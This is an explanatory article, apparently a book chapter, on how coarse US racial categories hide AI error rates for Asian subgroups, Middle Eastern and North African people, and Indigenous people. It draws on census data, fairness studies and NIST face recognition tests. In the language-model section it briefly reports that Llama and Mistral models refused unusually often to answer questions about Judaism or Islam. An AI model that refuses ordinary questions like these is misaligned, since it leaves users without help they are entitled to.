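Asian Americans have a median household income of $91,828, and 55 per cent hold a bachelor's degree, according to 2022 figures in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025). The figures are $125,319 and 75 per cent for Asian Indians, but $71,014 and 32 per cent for Vietnamese Americans. Critics call the belief that all Asian Americans are successful the "model minority" myth.

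Science policy classifies all Asian people by the group's high average. The National Science Foundation defines underrepresented minorities as Black, Hispanic, and American Indian or Alaska Native people. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2024) points out that this groups Asian students with White students. The National Institutes of Health generally uses the same definition, though it allows exceptions. WHRO (2021) interviewed a Hmong scientist who had never met another Hmong scientist in her field and was "dumbfounded" to learn that she did not count as underrepresented.

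Fairness researchers have adopted this division too. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used the records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large public university to predict who would not return after a year. They tested whether including four protected attributes made the models fairer, and found that it helped marginally. One of the attributes was underrepresented minority status, which they defined as "not Asian or White". They chose it because policymakers commonly use it to set goals for equality, which is reasonable if the university wants to track those goals. But the definition puts Asian students in the comparison group. If a model failed to identify many Cambodian students who were about to drop out, the test would count those errors as affecting the advantaged group.

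This coding can also hide the disadvantage of Black students. Shafer, Mahmood and Stelzer (2021), in *Impact of broad categorization on statistical results*, found no racial inequity in university physics grades when they compared underrepresented students with everyone else. When they separated the groups, both Black and Asian American students had lower grades than White students. To see how this can happen, suppose a course has equal numbers of White, Asian, Black and Hispanic students. White and Hispanic students average 3.0, and Asian and Black students average 2.8. White and Asian students together average 2.9, as do Black and Hispanic students, so the comparison finds no gap.

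Le and colleagues looked for differences among Asian students, using tests of basic mechanics from 493 physics courses at 64 US institutions. At the end of the course, the estimated average scores of 19 Asian subgroups, some multiracial, spanned 15.4 percentage points. The lowest-scoring subgroup finished at about the level where the highest-scoring one had started. The extremes are uncertain because a subgroup needed only ten responses on either test to qualify. The researchers withheld the subgroups' names to direct attention to the overall pattern, so a university can't use the results to decide which students need support.

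The CFPB's *Asian American and Pacific Islanders in the Mortgage Market* observes that studies often portray these borrowers as similar to White ones, which overlooks subgroups whose finances are closer to those of Black or Hispanic borrowers. Lenders may treat even the average Asian applicant differently from the average White one. In Urban Institute figures reported in the National Association of Realtors' *Asian Americans Disproportionately Denied Mortgages*, lenders turned down 8.7 per cent of Asian applicants and 6.7 per cent of White applicants, although Asian applicants had a higher median credit score (761 against 748). Lenders also consider debts, savings and the property, so the difference in denial rates doesn't prove discrimination. But a fairness test that counted Asian applicants as White would understate how much more often lenders turn down Black and Hispanic applicants than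 White ones.

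## What is lost when Middle Eastern and North African people are counted as White?

People of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) descent usually have no label of their own in demographic records. Federal agencies have long recorded them as White, and many have yet to adopt the MENA category introduced by the 2024 revision of Directive 15. A researcher who counts Asian applicants as White can use the original records to separate them again, but usually can't do this for MENA applicants. When a survey offers a MENA option, most people of MENA descent choose it. AI tests that rely on the older labels count errors about MENA people as errors about White people, so how well AI systems work for MENA people is largely unknown.

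### How absorption hides an error rate

Suppose a bank's records label 10,000 creditworthy applicants as White, and 200 of them (2 per cent) are MENA. The bank's model wrongly turns down 20 per cent of the MENA applicants and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 40 errors among MENA applicants and 980 among the others, so the error rate for all applicants labelled White is 10.2 per cent. The table varies the MENA error rate, keeps the rate for the other White applicants at 10 per cent, and assumes a rate of 15 per cent for Black applicants.

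| True MENA error rate | Recorded White rate | Measured Black/White gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 10.2% | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 10.8% | 4.2 points |
| 100% | 11.8% | 3.2 points |

Even if the model turned down every creditworthy MENA applicant, the White rate would rise by less than two points. An evaluator who sees only the recorded rates for Black and White applicants can't tell which row is true, because the error rate for the other White applicants is unknown too. The bank would also see a rate of 10.2 per cent if the model made errors equally often for MENA and other White applicants. With 10,000 applicants, the margin of error is about 0.6 points either way, three times the effect in the second row. More data would narrow it, but even an exact figure would not help without the rate for other White applicants to compare it to.

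The harm from counting Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) people as White falls almost entirely on MENA people. The Black/White comparison changes little because they are such a small share of the people counted as White. If that share is 2 per cent and the MENA error rate is double the White rate, the measured gap moves by 0.2 points. By comparison, Hispanic people made up about 16 per cent of the people whom courts recorded as White, enough to move the gap by several points.

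MENA people can make up a large share of those recorded as White in local data. *Differences in health behaviors and health outcomes*, which compares Arab Americans with White people in California, notes that most research on Arab American health comes from Michigan, where many live in and around Dearborn. If 40 per cent of a hospital's patients recorded as White were MENA, the error rates in the bank example would give a White rate of 14 per cent. A true gap of 5 points between Black patients and the other White patients would then appear as 1 point.

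In the survey for *Characterizing Social Determinants of Health in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, two of the 43 White participants were MENA, and they reported more discrimination and mistrust. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the White group's scores. Two people are too few for a separate estimate, but the researchers could see the problem because they knew which participants were MENA.

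Researchers and officials sometimes reclassify people as White after they write in a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records*, a pooled analysis of child health studies, moved 33 participants from "other" to White because of written answers such as "Lebanese", even though it calls the federal classification inappropriate. The Census Bureau has recoded answers in the same way. An evaluator who reports a separate result for "other" may therefore still find no MENA people in it.

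### How people from the region became White by law

The classification began with citizenship law. In 1790 Congress limited naturalisation to "free white persons", and in 1870 it added people of African birth or descent. Immigrants from Ottoman Syria, which included present-day Lebanon, could therefore become citizens only if a judge accepted that they were White. Citizenship brought the right to vote, and several western states barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022), in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived*, write that earlier generations also sought White status to signal that they had entered the American mainstream.

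Judges disagreed about who qualified as White. In 1909 a federal judge in Georgia accepted Costa Najour, a Syrian Christian, as White. In 1914 a judge in South Carolina rejected another Syrian, George Dow, but an appeals court reversed that decision the following year and held that Syrians were White. Muslims from the region had less success at first. In 1942 a judge in Detroit refused citizenship to Ahmed Hassan, a Yemeni, citing skin colour and the distance between Muslim culture and that of Christian Europe.

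Two years later a judge in Massachusetts granted citizenship to Mohamed Mohriez, an Arab born in Arabia. Maghbouleh and colleagues trace the present classification to this 1944 ruling, which treated everyone from the region as White, whatever their religion. The ruling did not bind other courts, but the immigration service had already taken the same view. Congress abolished the racial test for citizenship in 1952, but the classification remained, and in 1977 Directive 15 made it part of federal statistics.

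The judges were deciding who could become a citizen, so their rulings are poor evidence of how employers, lenders or neighbours treated these groups then or treat them now.

### How others see MENA people, and how they see themselves

Maghbouleh and colleagues tested both questions with online experiments in the summer of 2021. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 421 non-Hispanic White adults and 333 people who had already described themselves as Middle Eastern. They used a second platform, Lucid, to recruit 329 people with at least one grandparent born in the region.

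In the first experiment, each participant read ten profiles of fictional people and classified each one as MENA, White or Black. The researchers randomly varied the name, religion, language, occupation, skin colour and family ancestry to estimate each trait's effect separately. White participants were 36 percentage points more likely to choose MENA when a profile listed Lebanese and Syrian ancestry than when it listed wholly European ancestry, and MENA participants were 51 points more likely. Common MENA names and languages raised that likelihood by 5 to 20 points in both groups, and describing someone as Muslim instead of Protestant raised it by 8 to 11. The same traits made participants less likely to choose White.

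These results matter for software that processes names. If people treat a name such as Khalid as a sign that someone is not White, a model trained on their writing or past decisions could learn to do the same, even though the test data label people with that name as White.

The second experiment repeated part of the Census Bureau's 2015 test. Half of the MENA participants saw the existing census categories, with Lebanese and Egyptian given as examples of White, and half saw a list that included MENA. In the Prolific sample, 80 per cent of those who saw the existing categories identified as White and 15 per cent chose "some other race". When MENA was an option, 88 per cent chose it, either alone (59 per cent) or with another category, while 11 per cent chose White alone and nobody chose "some other race" alone.

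The 88 per cent figure is probably too high for the whole population, because Prolific's participants had already called themselves Middle Eastern. Its screening question also had no North African option. The team selected the Lucid sample by grandparents' birthplace. Answers in that sample varied more, but the MENA option greatly reduced the share choosing White alone there too. Neither sample was random, and the researchers present their comparisons between smaller subgroups as preliminary.

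### Why estimates of the population range from 3.1 to 5.2 million

The missing category also makes the group hard to count. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimate the 2024 population at 3.1 million when they count only people who reported a MENA ancestry, and 5.2 million when they also use birthplace, language, family relationships and race. *Pew estimates U.S. Middle Eastern and North African population* (2026), a news report on the analysis, gives the range as 0.9 to 1.5 per cent of US residents. If about 60 per cent of residents appear in federal data as White, and nearly all MENA people are among them, the MENA share of White records is between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, so the 2 per cent in the bank example is realistic.

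| Year | Ancestry only | Ancestry and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 810,000 | 1,231,000 |
| 2000 | 1,692,000 | 2,590,000 |
| 2021 | 2,927,000 | 4,617,000 |
| 2024 | 3,095,000 | 5,197,000 |

Both series show long-term growth, but the recent increase in the broader one is harder to interpret because only its 2024 estimate used race. Between 2021 and 2024 the broader estimate grew by 580,000 and the ancestry estimate by 168,000, and some of that difference may come from the change in method. The 2020 census, which invited people to write in their origins under the race question, gives a figure between the two. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Census Shows 3.5 Million Middle Eastern Residents in US* reports that more than 3.5 million people wrote in a MENA origin, alone or with another origin.

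Fairness researchers who build tests from American Community Survey records can identify many of the MENA people counted as White, because the survey asks about ancestry separately from race. But ancestry alone misses about 40 per cent of the people in Pew's broader estimate, who would stay in the White comparison group.

### What "Arab", "Muslim" and "MENA" each measure

Most research on how AI systems treat Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) people concerns religion, which the census doesn't ask about. "Muslim" describes a religion, "Arab" a language and culture, "Iranian" a nationality, and "MENA" a region of origin. One in five American Muslims is Black. *Distributional Environmental Injustices for a Minority Group without Minority Status*, a study of air pollution, reports that over two-thirds of Arab Americans are Christian, although more than 90 per cent of people in the Middle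 East and North Africa are Muslim. Pew Research Center (2026) counted 750,000 Iranian Americans in 2024, most of whom are MENA but not Arab.

A test that changes "Christian" to "Muslim" in a prompt therefore measures bias that also affects many Black and South Asian Americans, and it misses bias against a Lebanese Christian with an Arab name. The results can still be relevant to MENA people who are not Muslim. In the classification experiment, participants took Islam as a sign of MENA origin, and a model may conversely take an Arab name as a sign that someone is Muslim.

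### Language models, from GPT-3 to 2026

In the best-known study, from 2021, Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, openings such as "Two Muslims walked into a" to complete. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) recounts that violence appeared in 66 per cent of the completions about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for other religious groups. Developers then trained models to avoid openly offensive answers, but Babak Hemmatian and co-workers found that bias persisted in these later versions of GPT-3, and that common Muslim names could trigger it without any mention of religion.

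The evidence for newer models is thinner. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a paper on financial advice, cites two 2025 studies in which language models still linked Islam disproportionately with violence and terrorism. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that the Llama and Mistral models refused unusually often to answer questions about Judaism or Islam. It also cites a 2026 survey that found religious bias understudied compared with other kinds.

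*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a useful design in which models summarise refugee claims, assess loans and screen job applicants, with only the person's religious identity changed. The abstract reports large gaps that disadvantage Muslims, but the paper describes its numerical results as placeholders, so they are not evidence of such gaps.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest recent test of Arab names. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg gave 19 models short self-introductions that differed only in the first name. The models answered 39 yes/no questions about each person, such as whether the person was intelligent or lazy. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes for Arab names than for White names, averaged over the 19 models.

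| Trait | Difference, Arab minus White | Models leaning the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +7.6 points | 19 |
| Intelligent | +3.8 points | 17 |
| Ambitious | +2.4 points | 18 |
| Angry | −2.4 points | 18 |
| Good communicator | −2.4 points | 17 |
| Warm | −2.4 points | 16 |
| Self-disciplined | −2.6 points | 18 |

Models rated people with Arab names as more capable but less likeable in some respects, and their ratings for aggression barely differed (+0.2 points). The aggression result doesn't show that models no longer associate Muslims with violence, because answering a yes/no question about a bland introduction is a different task from finishing a sentence about Muslims. Most of the differences were small. Of the 741 combinations of model and question for Arab names, 37 showed a statistically significant difference, and 12 of those concerned hireability.

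The federal categories made this test harder to run. Törnberg took the names from a dataset based on voter registrations in six Southern states, which has columns for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other" but none for Arab or MENA, so Törnberg had to search the "Other" names for ones that a language model placed close to phrases such as "Arab person". The list includes Fatima and Mahmoud, but also Arlene, Alain and Rajesh, which few Americans would take for Arab names. Including them probably made the measured differences smaller.

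The way a model is asked to judge applicants can also affect the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. They retested an earlier finding that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. The rating advantage reappeared at about half its published size. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one. The models almost always recognised an obvious test for bias, and an applicant's place in the list had as large an effect as any demographic difference. Törnberg also had models judge each text separately, so the favourable result on hireability may not carry over to a system that ranks applicants.

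### What studies from other countries can show

Maghbouleh and colleagues report that, among North American and European countries that collect racial data, only the United States counts MENA people as White. They cite research from Canada and Australia, which record MENA people separately, showing that MENA people report more discrimination than White people do, at rates similar to those of other minorities. This research shows that officials can measure the group, and it gives a reason to suspect that similar differences go undetected in American data.

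European research cannot establish an AI system's error rate for Middle Eastern and North African people in the United States. Immigrants from the region differ between countries in religion, nationality and date of arrival, and an AI system learns from the records of the place where its developers built it. A European study of North African Muslims, for example, would provide little evidence about the treatment of Lebanese Christians in Michigan. Törnberg similarly warns that names that signal a group to Americans may not do so elsewhere.

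Studies of language models can apply across countries more easily, because people in many countries use the same model, but they often address a different question. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), a review in which three-quarters of the research teams were North American, includes a comparison of models' answers with values surveys from Egypt and the United States. Telling the model whose viewpoint to adopt brought its answers closer to the survey results. The comparison measures how well a model represents the opinions of people in Egypt, but a model could do that well and still assess an Egyptian American's loan application unfairly.

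### Objections to a separate category

Some MENA people fear, with some reason, that a separate category would help the government watch them. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave tables of where people of Arab ancestry lived, including a breakdown by ZIP code, to the agencies responsible for border security. The tables contained no names and the Bureau broke no law, but statistics can be sensitive even when they identify nobody. Maghbouleh and colleagues support the new category but still call the privacy concerns real. These concerns apply less to a fairness test that publishes only error rates, although somebody must still hold the individual labels while the test runs.

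Other people don't regard themselves as MENA. Even when they could choose MENA, 25 per cent of Christians in the combined samples chose White alone, compared with 6 per cent of Muslims. The figure was also 25 per cent among people whose families had been in the country for three generations or more, and 5 per cent among the children of immigrants. Among people with North African ancestry, 12 per cent chose Black alone. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a few people who commented on the 2024 revision also said that some people identify as White rather than MENA.

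The new box is optional, so these preferences are a reason to let people choose freely, not to withhold the option. They do affect what a test measures. Suppose a tool's error rate is 30 per cent for MENA Muslims and 10 per cent for MENA Christians, and the two groups are the same size. If people choose White alone at the rates above, and so are not counted as MENA, the measured MENA error rate would be about 21 per cent instead of 20. That distortion is far smaller than the one in the bank example, where the MENA result disappeared.

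Who belongs in the category is harder to settle. In 1997 OMB postponed a decision partly because the public did not agree on whether language or geography should define the group. Many commenters on the 2024 revision wanted the category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, yet most people from those groups had not chosen MENA in the 2015 test. Somali and Sudanese Americans usually appear in federal data as Black, so a researcher who uses a broad definition will find MENA people in both groups of a Black/White test. Two evaluators could report different MENA error rates for the same system if only one of them counted Somalis. They could avoid the confusion by keeping each person's written answer and stating which origins they counted.

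Rutgers' *Research points to "cycle of exclusion and discrimination"* describes a study that found an indirect link between whether MENA Americans are perceived as White and discrimination against them. The researchers suggest that public awareness of this discrimination may lead to more of it. If so, how people publicise a disparity matters, but a developer can look for one and correct it without publicity.

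## Why do Indigenous people so often drop out of fairness tests?

Indigenous people make up such a small share of most US datasets that their error rate is usually too uncertain to publish. Researchers therefore tend to delete the group or move it into "other". Common counting rules shrink it further by leaving out anyone who also reports a second race or Hispanic origin. A large federal study of face recognition included American Indians in 2019, and they had the highest rate of false matches of the four racial groups it compared. The agency's summary tables no longer include them.

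### What ten people can show

Imagine that a researcher tests a court tool on a file with ten Indigenous defendants who did not reoffend, and finds that the tool wrongly flagged three of them. The observed false positive rate is 30 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions from small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

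Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. In the invented court example from the first section, the false positive rate was 15 per cent for White defendants and 45 per cent for Hispanic defendants. Both rates fall within the interval, so a sample of ten Indigenous defendants is too small to determine whether the tool treated them better than the White group or worse than the Hispanic one. Even if the tool had flagged none of the ten, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent.

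To estimate a rate near 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 320 Indigenous people who did not reoffend. The Broward County file of COMPAS scores has 18 Native American defendants among 7,214 people. If 45 per cent of them reoffended, as in the file as a whole, about ten did not. A file with the same racial make-up would need roughly 235,000 defendants to include 320 Native Americans who did not reoffend.

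When the data include few Indigenous people, adding records from other groups barely improves the estimate of the gap. The variance of a difference between two rates is the sum of each group's own variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's rate and n is its number of people. If ten Indigenous people have a rate of 30 per cent and 400 White people have a rate of 15 per cent, the White group contributes less than 2 per cent of the total variance. Doubling the number of White people would cut the total by less than 1 per cent.

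### The asterisk

Statistical agencies often set a minimum sample size or a maximum margin of error for their published tables, and they print an asterisk or a dash in place of any estimate that doesn't meet it. They also withhold small counts to protect privacy. If a table showed that a lender turned down the only two Native applicants in a county, it would reveal the result for both. If the table still gave the total and every other group's count, a reader could find the missing count by subtraction, so the agency may have to withhold a second group's count too. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, has called the people these tables leave out the "Asterisk Nation."

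An asterisk is a fair way to mark weak data, but readers can easily mistake it for the absence of a problem. It also discards information. If the tool's false positive rate for White defendants were 5 per cent, an interval of 11 to 60 per cent for Indigenous defendants would be evidence of a disparity, even with ten people. Where privacy allows, printing the wide interval gives readers more information than an asterisk and lets later analysts combine the figure with results from other places.

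### A political status as well as an ancestry

The US government recognises more than 570 tribes as governments, and each decides who its citizens are. The Navajo Nation requires at least one-quarter Navajo ancestry. The Cherokee Nation sets no minimum but requires descent from someone on a roll that federal officials compiled around 1900. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for members of recognised tribes at the Bureau of Indian Affairs because it regarded the preference as political, not racial. Federal agencies also deal with tribes as governments when making policy. Before revising Directive 15 in 2024, the Office of Management and Budget consulted tribal leaders and members, in addition to holding meetings for the general public.

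Tribal citizenship and reported race do not always match. The Cherokee roll included Freedmen (Black people whom Cherokee owners had enslaved, and their families), and the descendants of those Freedmen are eligible for citizenship today. A Cherokee citizen who ticks only "Black" on a form will appear in a fairness test as Black. Other people tick "American Indian" because of an ancestor but belong to no tribe.

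A fairness test that compares results by race can miss a fault that depends on tribal citizenship. If a bank's identity-checking software rejected tribal identity cards, it would harm the citizens who rely on those cards, whatever race they report. A comparison by race would average their results with those of American Indians who showed a driving licence, making the problem look smaller than it is.

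The federal definition of American Indian or Alaska Native has also changed. In 1977 it covered the original peoples of North America who maintained cultural identification through tribal affiliation or community recognition. The 1997 version added Central and South America and kept a similar condition. The 2024 version dropped the condition and named Aztec and Maya among its examples. A Maya immigrant from Guatemala was therefore excluded in 1977, included after 1997 if they kept a community attachment, and included without conditions in 2024.

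### How "American Indian alone, not Hispanic" shrinks the count

Many researchers want each person to appear in exactly one row of a table. A common way to do this is to count anyone of Hispanic origin as Hispanic, put everyone else who reports two or more races in a "multiracial" row, and sort the rest by race. Applied to the 2020 census, this rule puts more than three-quarters of the people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native in other rows.

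| Who counts as American Indian or Alaska Native | People in the 2020 census | Expected in a random sample of 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reported it, alone or with another race | 9.7 million | 292 |
| Those who reported no other race | 3.7 million | 112 |
| Those who reported no other race and are not Hispanic | 2.3 million | 68 |

Even the broadest rule yields only 292 people, fewer than the 320 in the court example. Only some of those 292 would have the true outcome needed to calculate a given error rate.

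The broadest rule is not always best, because it can hide a problem in the narrow group, just as a single Asian label can. If a model is wrong for 25 per cent of the 68 people in the last row and 12 per cent of the other 224, its error rate for all 292 is about 15 per cent. A researcher who has the original answers can report both rates, though the rate for the 68 people will have a wide margin of error.

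The broad count also depends heavily on how the Census Bureau asks the question and codes the answers. From 5.2 million in 2010, it grew by well over 80 percent in ten years, far more than births could explain. The 2020 form listed "Mayan" and "Aztec" as example write-in answers, and the Bureau changed how it processed written answers. About 1.5 million of the people who reported no other race in 2020 were Hispanic.

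The combined question in the 2024 revision would change who counts as "American Indian alone". Under the older format, a Maya woman could answer yes to the Hispanic question and still have American Indian as her only race. On the combined question, ticking both Hispanic and American Indian would put her in two categories, so a table of "American Indian alone" would leave her out. The American Community Survey is keeping the older format for now.

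### What tribes could lose if the census stopped asking about race

The census already misses American Indian and Alaska Native people more often than non-Hispanic White people. The Census Bureau checks each count with a follow-up survey, which found this gap in 2020, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Bureau estimated that it had missed a net 5.6 per cent of the Native population on reservations that year.

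In 2024, the Census Bureau chose six sites for a 2026 trial of its 2030 census methods, including tribal lands in Arizona, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Turning the U.S. Census on Its Head*. Axios' *Trump officials push citizenship question in test survey for 2030 census* (2026) reports that the trial now covers only sites in Alabama and South Carolina.

Removing the race question would cause a different problem, because even an accurate headcount would not show who is Native. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race*, published in December 2026, warns that Native American rights and funding would suffer, and suggests ways to make federal data collection work better for Native people. The Native American Rights Fund, a legal organisation, makes a similar case. *What Proposed 2030 Census Changes Could Mean for Native Communities*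 (Fosha, 2026) says the changes could make it harder to protect Native voting rights, uphold federal obligations to tribes and direct resources to Native communities.

The effect on funding is easiest to trace. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* explains that some tribal grant programmes allocate money using the census count of American Indian and Alaska Native people. Without a new count, officials would have to keep using the 2020 figures or find a substitute. In voting cases, lawyers use census counts for very small areas to show where Native voters live.

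Losing data on Native people would not end the government's legal duties to tribes, which rest on treaties, statutes and tribes' political status. Tribal enrolment lists could replace some of the data, but they cover only tribal citizens, not everyone who identifies as Native, and each list belongs to the tribe that keeps it. Fairness testing would mainly lose a reliable figure for checking whether a dataset has too few Native people.

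### A face recognition test that included American Indians

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face recognition software submitted by companies and universities. Its running report from July 2019 gave separate accuracy results on police mugshots for Black women, Black men, White women and White men (NIST, 2019). Five months later, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* added American Indian and Asian people to the comparison (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

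Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and declares a match if the similarity score reaches a set threshold. A false match, or false positive, occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold. A false non-match, or false negative, occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. Operators normally use one threshold for everyone, so a group whose faces tend to produce higher scores gets more false matches.

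The whole study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The images were mugshots, visa photographs, and photographs from border crossings and applications for immigration benefits. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a rough guide to race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

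In the mugshot test of false matches, the team divided people into eight groups by sex and four races. They ran 126 algorithms on 3 million comparisons for each group. For each algorithm, they set the threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between White men produced a false match, then measured how often the same threshold produced false matches in the other seven groups.

| Group in the mugshots | False matches | False non-matches |
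|---|---|---|
| American Indian | Highest overall; in one algorithm, 68 times the White male rate for women and 47 times for men | Higher than for Black or White people |
| Asian | Higher than for White people, by about ten times or more among women | Higher than for Black or White people |
| Black | Higher than for White people, by about ten times or more among women | Lowest of the four |
| White | One in 10,000 for men, by design | Higher than for Black people |

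A comparison of only the Black and White rows would show that Black people had more false matches and fewer false non-matches than White people. It would leave out the group with the most false matches, and it would not show that American Indian and Asian people had more errors of both types than White people.

The order of the groups varied by sex and algorithm, and the figures of 68 and 47 come from a single algorithm, so they do not describe face recognition in general. Grother and colleagues did not know why the American Indian rates were so high. They considered whether police had filed some people under two identities, which would make correct matches look false, but thought this unlikely because fingerprints backed up the identities in the database. The differences in false non-matches are less certain. Ageing makes people harder to match, so longer gaps between photographs in some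 groups could have produced these differences.

The "American Indian" label has limits too. It came from a law enforcement data standard that covers Alaska Natives and people with origins in the 48 contiguous states or Alaska who maintain a tribal or community connection, so an Indigenous person from Guatemala could belong to the census category but not to this one.

The study could get precise measurements for a small group because each photograph can be used in many comparisons. About 2,450 people form 3 million different pairs. Those pairs carry less information than 3 million separate people would, because an unusual face affects every pair it appears in. But this design avoids most of the problem in the court example, where each defendant supplies only one result.

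### How much do these differences matter?

Most of the rates were low in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, reports in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group in the mugshots, including American Indians. The algorithm with the 68-fold difference wrongly matched 0.68 per cent of pairs of American Indian women.

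A low rate can still cause many errors when the software searches a database instead of comparing two photographs. If a search consists of separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where FMR is the false match rate. For a White man searched against 100 other White men, at a rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent. For an American Indian woman searched against 100 other American Indian women, at 0.68 per cent, it is about 49 per cent. Real operators can choose stricter thresholds for large searches, and some search algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons. Grother and colleagues found that the differences usually carried over to searches, although a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives.

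The harm also depends on how people use the software. In some police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. A higher false match rate then barely changes the length of the list, and the danger is that an officer picks the wrong person from it.

### The exception for some Chinese algorithms

In the immigration application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. The rates often differed by a factor of 100. People from South Asia and Central America also had high rates, though slightly lower than those of the African and East Asian groups. The study put Iran and Iraq in its South Asian region, so it gave no separate regional result for the Middle East.

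Several algorithms developed in China, including those from Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu, did not have the high false match rate for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter and shows that such differences are not inevitable. Yitu had told a meeting in 2017 that its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Its algorithm also gave false match rates close to the target for West Africans, and in the mugshots it reduced the difference for Asian and Black women.

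The developer's location alone did not ensure low rates. Other algorithms from China, such as SenseTime's, had high rates for East Asian faces, and the few algorithms the team believed came from India or Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. The team did not train any algorithms, so it could not test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, American Indians are at a disadvantage because they are not the majority in any large developer's home population.

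### What NIST measures now

NIST now publishes summary tables that let buyers compare how evenly each algorithm performs across groups. For each algorithm, the one-to-one results in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, give the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, and several measures of how widely the rates vary. The results cover five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, but do not include an American Indian group.

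The table for database searches also leaves out Indigenous people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. The database contains about 728,000 border photographs of 350,000 people, and the searches use about 858,000 photographs from application offices. NIST chose countries with little recent migration between continents so that birthplace would be a reasonable guide to ethnicity. This ruled out countries such as France, Britain and the United States. NIST keeps East and South Asia separate because a single Asian group would combine people who look too different.

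One algorithm in this test had a false alarm rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, while another's rate for every group was within three times its rate for European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. This allows more false matches but explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference.

These tables are more useful than the 2019 study for choosing among recent algorithms, but they cannot show whether the American Indian result has improved. Birth in West Africa is an imperfect proxy for African ancestry in the United States, but none of the four regions in the search test provides a comparable proxy for American Indians. A developer could bring the rates for all the measured groups close together, score well on equality, and still have a far higher rate for American Indians.

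### Who should control the data?

Many Indigenous scholars and leaders object to outsiders deciding to collect more data about Indigenous people, even though more data is the obvious remedy. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern how others collect, hold and use data about them. For US tribes, the argument follows from their status as governments with authority over their citizens and territory.

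Individual consent may not protect a group. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who believed it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient origins. Findings about a tribe's ancestry or rates of mental illness affect all its members, including those who never gave blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

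The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They respond to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make datasets easy to find and reuse. Makers of fairness benchmarks normally follow the open-data approach and publish their records so that anyone can test a model on them. After that, a tribe has no practical way to limit how the records are used.

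The conflict is especially clear in face recognition. NIST gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause of high false match rates, so a developer might want many more photographs of Native people. Training on them could reduce false accusations, but it would also make the software better at identifying Native people at a protest or on a reservation. A tribe might prefer to keep the software off its land, but refusing to provide photographs does not stop a city's police from using it on Native residents. The 2019 result came from police photographs of people who had not volunteered for research.

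The sovereignty claim is strongest for data that a tribe holds or that could reveal something about the tribe as a community. It is a weaker reason to leave Indigenous people out of tests of software already used on them, since its errors affect them either way. It is also unclear who should decide for people who identify as Native but belong to no tribe, or for citizens of many different tribes who live in one city.

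As a compromise, a tribe could keep the labelled records, run the developer's system on its own computers and release only the error rates. The developer would learn whether the system works without receiving anyone's photograph or file. A small tribe might still have too few records for a useful estimate. Several tribes could pool their results, but each would have to agree, and a pooled rate could hide differences between them.

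## Which groups do bias tests of AI hiring tools cover?

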